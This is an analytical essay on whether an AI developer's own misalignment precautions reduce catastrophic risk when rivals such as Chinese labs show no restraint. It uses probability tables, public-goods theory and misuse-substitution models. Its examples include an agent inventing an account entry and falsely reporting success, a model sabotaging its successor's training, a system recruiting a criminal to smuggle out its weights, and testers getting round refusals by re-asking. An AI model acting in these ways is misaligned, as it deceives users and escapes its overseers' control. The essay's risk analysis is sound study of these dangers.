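# Reducing misalignment risk from one's own AI models when rivals show no restraint

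## What is being claimed, and what does a reader need to know first?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. An AI company can reduce this risk by training its models differently, testing and monitoring them more closely, or refusing to deploy a misaligned one. But companies in several countries are building such models, and people in politics and the industry disagree about whether one company's precautions achieve anything if others take fewer.

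Doubters usually ask why anyone should bother if China will not. The question came up repeatedly in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that President Trump also saw the matter as a contest with China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposals too, calling them "fearmongering", though Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, suggest that this position could change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

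One reply to the objection is that even if rivals do nothing, a developer that refuses to deploy a model it cannot control removes one possible cause of a disaster that would hurt everybody, including people in the rivals' countries. This reply is weaker when the danger comes from people who want to do harm. Once a comparable model without safeguards is available, those people can use it instead, so the careful developer's safeguards prevent less.

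### Misalignment and misuse

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent (a model that can do a task on a computer by itself) to find out why the month's accounts do not balance. The agent invents an entry that makes the totals agree and reports the problem solved. This is a small-scale example of misalignment, because neither the owner nor the company that built the agent wanted a false entry.

Suppose a scammer tries to get bank customers' passwords by asking a model to write messages that appear to come from the bank. If the model does what the scammer wants, the result is misuse, which is harm that a person chooses to do with the help of an AI system.

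The password theft depends on a swindler, and the shop has no such person. If one model refuses to help the swindler, he can try another or write the messages himself. But if the shop's agent doesn't falsify the accounts, nobody will look for another that does. An owner who discovers a false entry will look for an agent that does not cheat, so the freedom to switch favours the safer product, provided that the owner discovers the entry.

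In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system. They count a case as misalignment only if the system in some sense knows that it is acting against the developer's intent. They put mistakes in a separate category, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The definition at the start of this section is looser and does not require anyone to determine what a model knows.

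The remedies differ too. To address misuse, Shah and colleagues would keep dangerous abilities from people likely to misuse them by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring requests, restricting some functions to vetted users, and protecting the model from theft. To address misalignment, they would first try to train the model to have the intended aims. In case that fails, they would treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The measures against misalignment all apply to the developer's own system, and whether they work does not depend on what a criminal could get elsewhere.

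The two dangers can still occur together. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle a copy of itself out of the developer's computers. Work on one danger can also make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. A model that faithfully does what people want will also do what malicious people want, unless something else stops it. Reducing misalignment therefore does not necessarily reduce the total danger from a company's model.

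Loss of control is the severe end of misalignment, where a system acts in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. Official definitions vary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Its definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

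Some people use "loss of control" for much less than this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting round one of its own restrictions is technically a loss of control. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree and cites a three-step scale from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. The steps are "deviation", which does some harm, "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. The argument about rivals matters mainly for the upper part of that scale. A false entry in a shop's books hurts the shop, but a system that nobody can shut down may hurt people who never dealt with its developer, so one company's restraint could be worth something to everyone else.

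### Developers and deployment

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the leaders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each counts the others as rivals, along with Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which trail by some months. Some Chinese developers have signed safety pledges, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, which joined 15 other companies in signing one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A rival that shows no restraint at all is therefore partly hypothetical, assumed in order to state the objection in its strongest form.

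Deployment means putting a model to work. Public deployment gives outside customers access to the model, while internal deployment keeps it inside the company, where it may write code, run experiments or check other models' output. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

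Keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk of misuse much more than the risk of misalignment. With no outside customers, only employees and thieves could misuse the model. But a misaligned model can cause harm without any outsider's involvement, and an internal one may have wide access to the company's computers. To remove that danger, a developer that withholds a model from the public would also have to stop using it internally, including to run the company's research.

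Some developers publish their model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that a person who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The Singapore Consensus adds that the spread of released weights is irreversible. Discussions of open weights mostly concern misuse, but irreversibility also matters for misalignment, because a developer that discovers a fault after publishing the weights can warn people but cannot recall the copies.

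### Safety frameworks and the measurement of risk

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what protections those capabilities require. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. One of them, the Shanghai AI Lab, is Chinese.

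Karnofsky describes these documents as sets of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay deployment or further development until it does. His example is a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The company may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. The Seoul pledge has the same structure. In the extreme case, its signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set.

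A model's absolute risk is the whole risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use, including what people can do without AI, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They note that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them.

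The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds, even when the model's capabilities stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a certain kind of cyberattack in the coming year is 5 per cent, and that a company's release of a new model without safeguards would raise it to 6 per cent. The model's marginal risk is then one percentage point. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, the baseline is already 6 per cent, and the company's release adds almost nothing, provided attackers gain nothing from having two such models.

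This reasoning has some force for misuse, because attackers can switch from one model to the other. It applies poorly to loss of control, because a rival's uncontrollable system does not make one's own less likely to escape. Each system adds to the overall chance of disaster, as the next section shows.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a developer should reduce its own misalignment risk "regardless of what China does" may mean any of these:

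- (a) Lowering one's own misalignment risk always helps somewhat.
- (b) It helps by the same amount whatever rivals do.
- (c) It is enough to make the world safe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes close to claiming that care helps somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also believes that a company that works this way can reduce the overall risk from AI. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since it justifies his company's existence. Part of the benefit he expects also comes from other companies copying good practice, which the objector says will not happen, so the claim that care helps has to hold even if no one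 copies it. The word "always" is the claim's weak point, because total risk could go up if holding a model back moves customers and money to a less careful developer.

The claim that making one's own model safer helps equally regardless of what rivals do is stronger and easier to refute. If a rival's system were certain to cause the same catastrophe anyway, a developer could not prevent it by making its own model safer. So the benefit must depend on rivals to some degree, at least when measured by whether a catastrophe happens at all, and that degree can be calculated.

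Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment bluntly denies that one company's care is enough. In his exchange with Singer, he says that if even one major developer defects from an industry consensus on slowing down, "we still face almost as much risk". He gives no estimate, and he is discussing a joint slowdown rather than one company's precautions. Taken literally, his remark would also cast doubt on the claim that care helps, because one company's efforts could hardly matter much if the efforts of nearly all of them do not. Amodei does not claim that one company's care is enough either, and he asks for legislation and coordination with China. Showing that one careful company cannot make the world safe therefore refutes a claim that few people make, but leaves open the more modest claim that care helps. The following sections examine each version.

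### Making a system safer, delaying it, and giving up the race

The objection is also persuasive partly because people misunderstand what a developer would have to do. Johnson, for example, ruled out a moratorium but said of the companies in the same remarks, "If they want to slow it down, they should." He was objecting to a general halt ordered by the government, and opposing that is very different from saying that a company should not fix its own models.

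A company can make a system safer before release through more testing, better training and closer monitoring, while it continues to compete. This work takes staff time and computing power. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that such safety work affects the race too little to matter, and that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

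Delaying a system means holding it back until its protections are ready, as the if-then commitments require. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities more generally, without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that pacing requires companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they do, but does not require them to halt training. Amodei thinks a company can manage some parts of his plan alone, and Anthropic committed by itself to letting evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. For limits on the pace of progress, he wants the industry to act together with government support. He presents coordination as the way to gain time without losing commercial advantage, so he evidently expects a company that slows down alone to lose some.

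Giving up the race means no longer building frontier models. Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

The China objection is strongest against giving up the race and weakest against ordinary safety work. Its strength against delay falls in between and depends on how long the delay is. In practice, one of these can lead to the next. Retraining a faulty model takes time, so safety work can cause delay, and a company whose repairs keep failing may hold a model back for so long that a rival overtakes it.

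## Why does making one's own model safer help if rivals do nothing?

A household that replaces its faulty wiring lowers the chance of a fire in its block of flats, even if the neighbours do not replace theirs. The risk of losing control of an AI system is similar under three assumptions, which make it possible to calculate, with simple probability, how much a developer's own care reduces the risk and how far that reduction depends on rivals.

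### The assumptions

One assumption is that the danger starts with the AI system itself, as in misalignment, rather than with a person who misuses it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) call this "autonomous AI misbehavior" in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. One of their examples is a model that sabotages its successor's training.

The argument also assumes that the developer decides whether the system runs, which is clearest before a model's release. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Any damage in those six weeks would have come from a system that only Anthropic was running and could have switched off. The assumption fails if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, because other people can then run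 the model. Being able to switch a system off is also of little practical use if the developer has not noticed that anything is wrong.

The final assumption is that rivals' behaviour stays fixed. Under it, they do not become more careful because one developer is careful, and they do not benefit from its delays. The part about delays is doubtful, and a later section drops it.

### The calculation

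Let p be the probability that the developer's own system causes a permanent loss of control within some period, and q the probability that a rival's system does. Suppose for now that the two are independent, so that the failure of one system would not make the failure of the other any more or less likely. The world avoids the catastrophe only if neither system causes it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The total risk is therefore:

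1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

If the developer lowers p by D, the total risk falls by D(1 − q). D is multiplied by (1 − q) because the rival's system would sometimes have caused the catastrophe anyway.

The table shows what happens when a developer reduces its own risk from 5 to 1 per cent. The figures are invented, because nobody has reliable estimates of p or q.

| Rival's risk (q) | Total risk if p = 5% | Total risk if p = 1% | Reduction (percentage points) |
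|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 1.99% | 3.96 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 99.05% | 99.01% | 0.04 |

The reduction is above zero in every row, and would be for any q below 100 per cent. It therefore follows from the assumptions that lowering one's own misalignment risk always helps somewhat. The stronger claim, that it helps by the same amount whatever rivals do, is only approximately true here, though the approximation is good when q is small. A rival with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe reduces the benefit by only a tenth.

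Someone who calls their own precautions pointless because rivals take none would have to think a rival's system is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The American politicians who raised the China objection in September 2026 were worried about losing a lead, and did not say that such a catastrophe was nearly certain.

The table may also show why the objection is appealing. When q is 1 per cent, the developer's work removes two thirds of the total risk, but when q is 50 per cent, it removes only about 4 per cent. Somebody looking at the remaining danger could easily conclude that the work was wasted. However, the work increases the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the same proportion whatever rivals do. That chance is (1 − p)(1 − q), so cutting p from 5 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, for any value of q.

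Small yearly differences also build up. Suppose the rival's risk of causing a catastrophe stays at 10 per cent a year. If the developer's risk is 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 21 per cent. If the developer cuts its risk to 1 per cent, that chance rises to about 32 per cent, and the average wait for a catastrophe rises from about seven years to about nine. So even if a rival is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, a careful developer gives people some extra time, which they could use to fix the problem.

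In *You Only Die Once*, the economists Heal and Kunreuther (2002) found the same factor in airline security. They consider an airline that can pay to screen the bags it loads itself but cannot screen bags that arrive from other airlines. If p₁ is the chance that it loads a bomb at its own counters, q₂ the chance that another airline passes one on to it, and L the loss when a bomb explodes, screening is worth p₁(1 − q₂)L to the airline, compared with p₁L if the other airline posed no risk. The plane can blow up only once, so an airline gains less from its own screening when it may receive a bomb from another airline.

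Heal and Kunreuther reach a less cheerful conclusion than the one above. In one of their examples, screening costs an airline 85 for each trip. It saves the airline 71.25 if no other airline screens, and 90 if the most dangerous of the others does. While the others do nothing, screening would make the airline's planes safer but cost more than it saves, so an airline that considers only its own losses will not screen.

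But the airline's calculation leaves out the benefit to other airlines, whose planes its screening also protects. An AI company can likewise leave out the benefit to others when it weighs a precaution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, points out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. A precaution that isn't worthwhile for the company may therefore still be very worthwhile for the world, which is what the claim under discussion is about.

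The benefit also depends on the number of rivals. With n rivals, each with risk q, the factor becomes (1 − q)ⁿ. Heal and Kunreuther show that on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others, the incentive to protect a machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. There are far fewer frontier developers than computers. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* counts between three and ten, and infers that a single developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. With nine careless rivals at 5 per cent each, cutting one's own risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent still reduces the total risk by about 2.5 points. With fifty such rivals, the reduction would be about 0.3 points. The argument for acting alone would therefore weaken if many more organisations could build dangerous systems.

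In the extreme case where two systems are both certain to cause a catastrophe, fixing only one achieves nothing, but fixing both prevents it. Each developer could truthfully say that its own carelessness made no difference. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. So a developer may still be responsible even when the calculated benefit of fixing its own system is zero.

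### Harms that can happen more than once

The factor (1 − q) comes from counting only whether a catastrophe happens at all. That makes sense for an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction. But most harm from misaligned AI adds up. If one company's agents falsify a shop's accounts and another company's agents delete a hospital's files, the total harm includes both losses.

For harms like these, expected losses add up. If a developer's systems cause an expected loss of $10 million a year and the developer halves that figure, the total falls by $5 million, whether rivals' systems cause an expected loss of zero or $1 billion. The stronger version of the claim is exactly true here, even if failures tend to happen together, because expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent.

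Williams and colleagues argue that the total harm from accidents, such as bad health advice from a chatbot, probably grows with the number of people exposed. A company that relaxes its protections therefore adds to the harm even if a competitor has already relaxed its own. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

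Some very large disasters also belong in this group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, among other criteria. A disaster of that size could happen twice. If a developer cuts the chance that its system will kill a million people from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths falls by 40,000, even if a rival's system has a 99 per cent chance of causing a similar disaster.

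This would not hold if the two disasters overlapped, for example because both systems would wreck the same power grid, or if the first disaster led governments to switch off every comparable system, which would prevent the second. In general, rivals' carelessness reduces the value of one's own care only to the extent that one catastrophe rules out another. The reduction applies in full to extinction or a permanent loss of control, which the table describes. The table understates the benefit of care for any disaster the world could recover from.

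### When systems fail for the same reason

The calculation also assumed that the two systems fail independently, which is unlikely. AI companies train similar kinds of models, often with similar methods, and a flaw in a shared method could affect every model trained with it.

Whether or not the two systems' failures are independent, the total risk is the rival's risk, q, plus the probability that one's own system fails and the rival's does not. Eliminating one's own risk, p, lowers the total by that second probability. Suppose p is 5 per cent and q is 10 per cent. Eliminating p then lowers the total risk by 4.5 percentage points if the failures are independent, by the full 5 points if they never occur together, and by nothing if the rival's system fails whenever one's own does.

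Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. One such condition is a sudden jump in capabilities, since a technique that keeps weaker models safe may stop working beyond a certain level. If two companies rely on the same technique, it could fail at both after such a jump.

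Dung and Mai focus mainly on a developer that stacks several safeguards on one system. In that case, correlated failures are bad because they make it more likely that every safeguard fails at once. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated.

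With two developers' systems, overlap has the opposite effect on the total risk, because for given values of p and q, more overlap means fewer cases in which at least one system fails. In the example with 5 and 10 per cent, the total risk is 14.5 per cent if failures are independent and 10 per cent if they overlap completely. However, more overlap also means that the careful developer can do less to reduce the total by itself.

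Two studies suggest that different companies' models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

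These results make complete independence hard to believe, but they do not measure how often two companies would both lose control of their models. Giving a wrong answer in a test is very different from escaping, and whether a misaligned model does serious damage depends partly on things that differ between companies, such as what it can access, who monitors it and how quickly they react. The models in these studies were also much weaker than those of late 2026. If Kim and colleagues are right that errors converge as accuracy rises, the overlap could now be larger.

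One company's precautions can still reduce the risk of catastrophe when its rival's system may share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a training method used by two companies is unsound. If it is unsound, each company's system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, depending on luck and on how the company uses it. If the method is sound, neither system will cause one. Overall, each system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is a 2.5 per cent chance that both do. The chance that at least one does is therefore 7.5 per cent. If one company eliminates its own risk, that chance falls by 2.5 percentage points, to 5 per cent. It would fall by 4.75 points if the two systems' failures were independent, so the common flaw removes nearly half the benefit.

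A developer gets the full benefit of fixing a fault when only its own model has it, because no rival's system would have failed in that way. The benefit may be much smaller if every model has the fault, at least while rivals leave theirs unfixed.

People can also learn from one failure in time to prevent the next. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, rejects 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as a naive formula for the combined risk from n AI systems, each with risk p. One reason is that a developer who sees a system make a competent but unsuccessful attempt to smuggle out its weights will probably watch similar systems more closely. This argument is about systems that one developer controls. Rivals would learn the same lesson only if the first attempt failed and the developer told them about it.

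### When one failure makes another worse

So far, a careless rival has either reduced the value of one's own care or left it unchanged. It could also increase it.

Williams and colleagues argue that a competitor's lax protections are a poor excuse for lowering one's own. They write that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, a second such model could double that probability. (If the failures are independent, the exact figure is 1.99 per cent.) They add that several escaped models might interact in unpredictable ways. The models could accidentally amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or deliberately exchange code and strategies, which might produce hybrid systems that are even harder to control.

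To see how this changes the result, it helps to separate a model's escape from the catastrophe that may follow. Let e be the chance that one's own model escapes and r the chance that a rival's does, and suppose that these are independent. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if one model has escaped, and b the chance if both have. Preventing one's own model from escaping then reduces the total risk by:

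e × [a + r(b − 2a)]

If b is more than twice a, this quantity rises with r, so containing one's own model helps more when the rival is less careful. Suppose that one's own model has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, that one escaped model causes a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time, and that two do so 80 per cent of the time. Containing one's own model then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the rival's model cannot escape, by 2.4 points if the rival's model has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and by 4 points if it has a 50 per cent chance.

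It is hard to say whether two escaped models would be more than twice as dangerous as one. Williams and colleagues offer their scenario as a possibility, without evidence that it would happen. Two misaligned systems with different aims might get in each other's way, or the first might do so much damage that the second added little. It seems at least as plausible as their scenario that two escapes could overwhelm the responders. Few people handle such emergencies, and a team that could contain one escaped model might not manage two in the same week.

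### Is this a weakest-link problem?

If the world is only as safe as its least careful AI company, as people sometimes say, then a careful company gains nothing by becoming even more careful. Economists can test such claims using ideas from the study of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. Protection from an uncontrollable AI system fits this definition, since people in China benefit when an American model does not escape, and nobody can exclude them.

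Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's contributions to a public good can combine in ways other than the simple sum economists had traditionally assumed. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides (X = min xᵢ, as given in Hirshleifer's 1985 correction), while under the best-shot rule it gets as much as its largest contributor provides.

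Barrett's book *Why Cooperate* (2007) applies a similar division to relations between states, with chapters on aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. His examples include climate change, polio and asteroids (Carnegie Council, *Why Cooperate*, 2007). One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Eradicating polio requires success in every country, because the virus can spread again from the last place it survives. Each country's emissions cuts limit climate change a little, whatever the others do.

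Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link idea to unsafe AI development because it could create risks for everyone wherever it takes place, much as a disease can cross borders. That premise is right, but it does not establish a weakest-link problem in Hirshleifer's sense, in which the world would be only as safe as its least safe system. Suppose again that the rival's risk is 10 per cent and the developer cuts its own from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. In a weakest-link problem, the total risk would stay at 10 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the total falls by 3.6 percentage points.

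Loss of control is closer to the additive type. When p and q are both small, the term pq in the formula is tiny, so the total risk is almost exactly p + q. The comparison with climate change is reasonable. A country that cuts its emissions does some good even if others burn more coal, but it may not do enough.

Loss of control would become a true weakest-link problem in some circumstances, such as complete overlap, where the rival's system fails in every case in which the developer's would. The total risk is then the larger of p and q. A chain behaves this way because every link bears the same load, so strengthening any link except the weakest does not help. A jump in capabilities that reached all companies at about the same time could put their systems under the same strain.

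It also matters whether someone is looking for the weakest point. Heal and Kunreuther note that terrorists will tend to attack the airlines with the worst security, and that burglars turn to other houses when one installs an alarm. People who want to misuse AI can similarly choose among models, so misuse needs a separate analysis. A misaligned model does not choose which company trains it, but after escaping it might look for the least secure data centre to run in. Preventing escapes is therefore mostly additive, meaning that each company's efforts reduce the total risk whatever its rivals do, whereas containing a model that has already escaped could depend heavily on the weakest defences anywhere.

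If careless rivals keep building more powerful systems year after year, the chance that at least one of them causes a permanent loss of control may approach 100 per cent. One company's care would then mainly delay the catastrophe, and the long-run outcome would depend on whether the careless developers change, just as eradicating polio depends on the last countries with the virus.

The best-shot rule fits research better than it fits running a model. If one company discovered a reliable way to align AI systems and published it, every developer could use it. Blomquist and colleagues give advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) as a possible example. But a rival that does nothing would not adopt the method, so the discovery would reduce p and leave q unchanged.

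The type of public good also affects how likely companies are to do the work. Hirshleifer found that people undercontribute much less under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary additive case, and more under the best-shot rule. If loss of control is roughly additive, developers are tempted to leave the work to others. Blomquist and colleagues mention an exception for actors, such as powerful states, that gain enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else contributes. Economists call these actors a privileged group. The US government could have good reason to pay to prevent an American model's escape if it expected most of the damage to occur in the United States, even if it cared nothing about people elsewhere and expected no help from China.

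## Why does the value of misuse safeguards depend on other available models?

When a company stops a criminal from using its model, he can look for another, so the benefit of stopping him depends on which other models he can find.

### An example of substitution

Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds 5 per cent of the time when attackers use a company's model without safeguards, and 1 per cent of the time when the model has them. If attackers have no better option, the safeguards prevent 40 of the 50 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in 1,000 attempts.

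The table shows what happens when attackers can use another company's model instead. The numbers are hypothetical, and the number of attempts stays the same throughout.

| Attackers' alternative | Success rate once the company adds safeguards | Reduction (percentage points) | Attacks prevented per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 1% | 4 | 40 |
| An equal model without safeguards; everyone switches | 5% | 0 | 0 |
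| An equal model without safeguards; a quarter do not switch | 4% | 1 | 10 |
| A model that gives a 2% success rate; everyone switches | 2% | 3 | 30 |

If a is the success rate with the best alternative, in per cent, and s is the share of attackers who switch to it, the reduction in percentage points is:

4 − s(a − 1)

This holds when a is between 1 and 5. Below 1, attackers would have no reason to switch. Above 5, the alternative would be better than the company's own model even if that model had no safeguards, so attackers who knew about the alternative would have used it from the start.

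An unguarded rival matters far more for misuse than for misalignment. If two systems could each independently cause a permanent loss of control, a rival's 5 per cent risk reduces the benefit of fixing one's own system by only a twentieth. But a rival's model that gives attackers a 5 per cent chance of success can remove the entire benefit of a misuse safeguard.

If every attacker switches to the least protected model, misuse is a weakest-link problem. For example, two companies might offer equally useful models without safeguards, and attackers might succeed 5 per cent of the time. If one company adds safeguards, attackers move to the other's model and the success rate stays at 5 per cent. If both do, it might fall to 1 per cent. If each company waits for the other, the rate never falls. The problem is worse if one of the models is open-weight, because its maker can't add safeguards to copies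 that people have already downloaded.

### Measuring what a model adds

The practice of judging AI models by their marginal risk goes back largely to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. They adapted a procedure from computer security, with six steps:

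1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed.
2. Establish how much risk there is without open models.
3. Establish what defences there are without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

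Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two dangers. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model in this way, attackers already had free tools for it, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 of them with earlier techniques. But open image models let people without expertise make pictures of a particular person. Some of these models run on a phone, so preventing their spread is not generally feasible.

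Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that these six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. A researcher might find, for example, that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not check whether the same information is already on the internet.

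The low estimate for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That estimate now looks out of date. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

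The method provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against the added risk, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out scenarios in which an AI system takes over, so applying their reasoning to loss of control extends it to a danger they did not analyse.

The method also runs into difficulty when many companies use it one after another. If ten releases in a row each raise an attack's success rate by half a percentage point, the rate rises by five points, although no single release looked serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls this "risk creep". A company could avoid it by comparing its models with the situation in a fixed year, such as 2023, but the Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

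### Do attackers switch?

Williams and colleagues ask when a company could lower its misuse safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing total risk. Even if the two models are equally capable, they say, attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and get no extra help from using both. In October 2025, they considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

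Some attackers may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they have never heard of. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to make a biological weapon and turns to a well-known but less capable model. If that model's maker relaxed its safeguards, this person would be more likely to succeed, even though a more dangerous model was already available.

Such ignorance is probably becoming rarer, because the press now reports which models lack safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses. It is therefore an unguarded alternative, though it may still give poor help.

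In cybercrime, attackers have found the alternatives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine software designed to test an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's computers.

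The resellers' business suggests that some attackers still find it worthwhile to get illicit access to hosted models instead of switching to open ones, perhaps because hosted models are more capable or easier to use. The NCSC does not say how many attackers take each route, so its remark does not give a value for s in the formula above.

The agency also said that AI had made the attackers faster and more persistent and had lowered their costs, though they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. The example at the start of this section omits part of this effect because it holds the number of attempts fixed. If a cheap open model lets attackers try three times as many targets, the number of successful attacks triples even if the success rate stays at 5 per cent.

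Williams and colleagues suggest that switching from a closed model to an open one could be relatively costly, since an attacker may need more computing power and may have to rebuild tools around the new model. After the switch, however, an open model can be cheaper to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares mid-2026 prices for a long simulated attack on a company network. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek. V4-Pro got less far in the attack than the others, so its low price partly reflects lower quality. It occasionally refused tasks in separate tests, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

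### Using two models together

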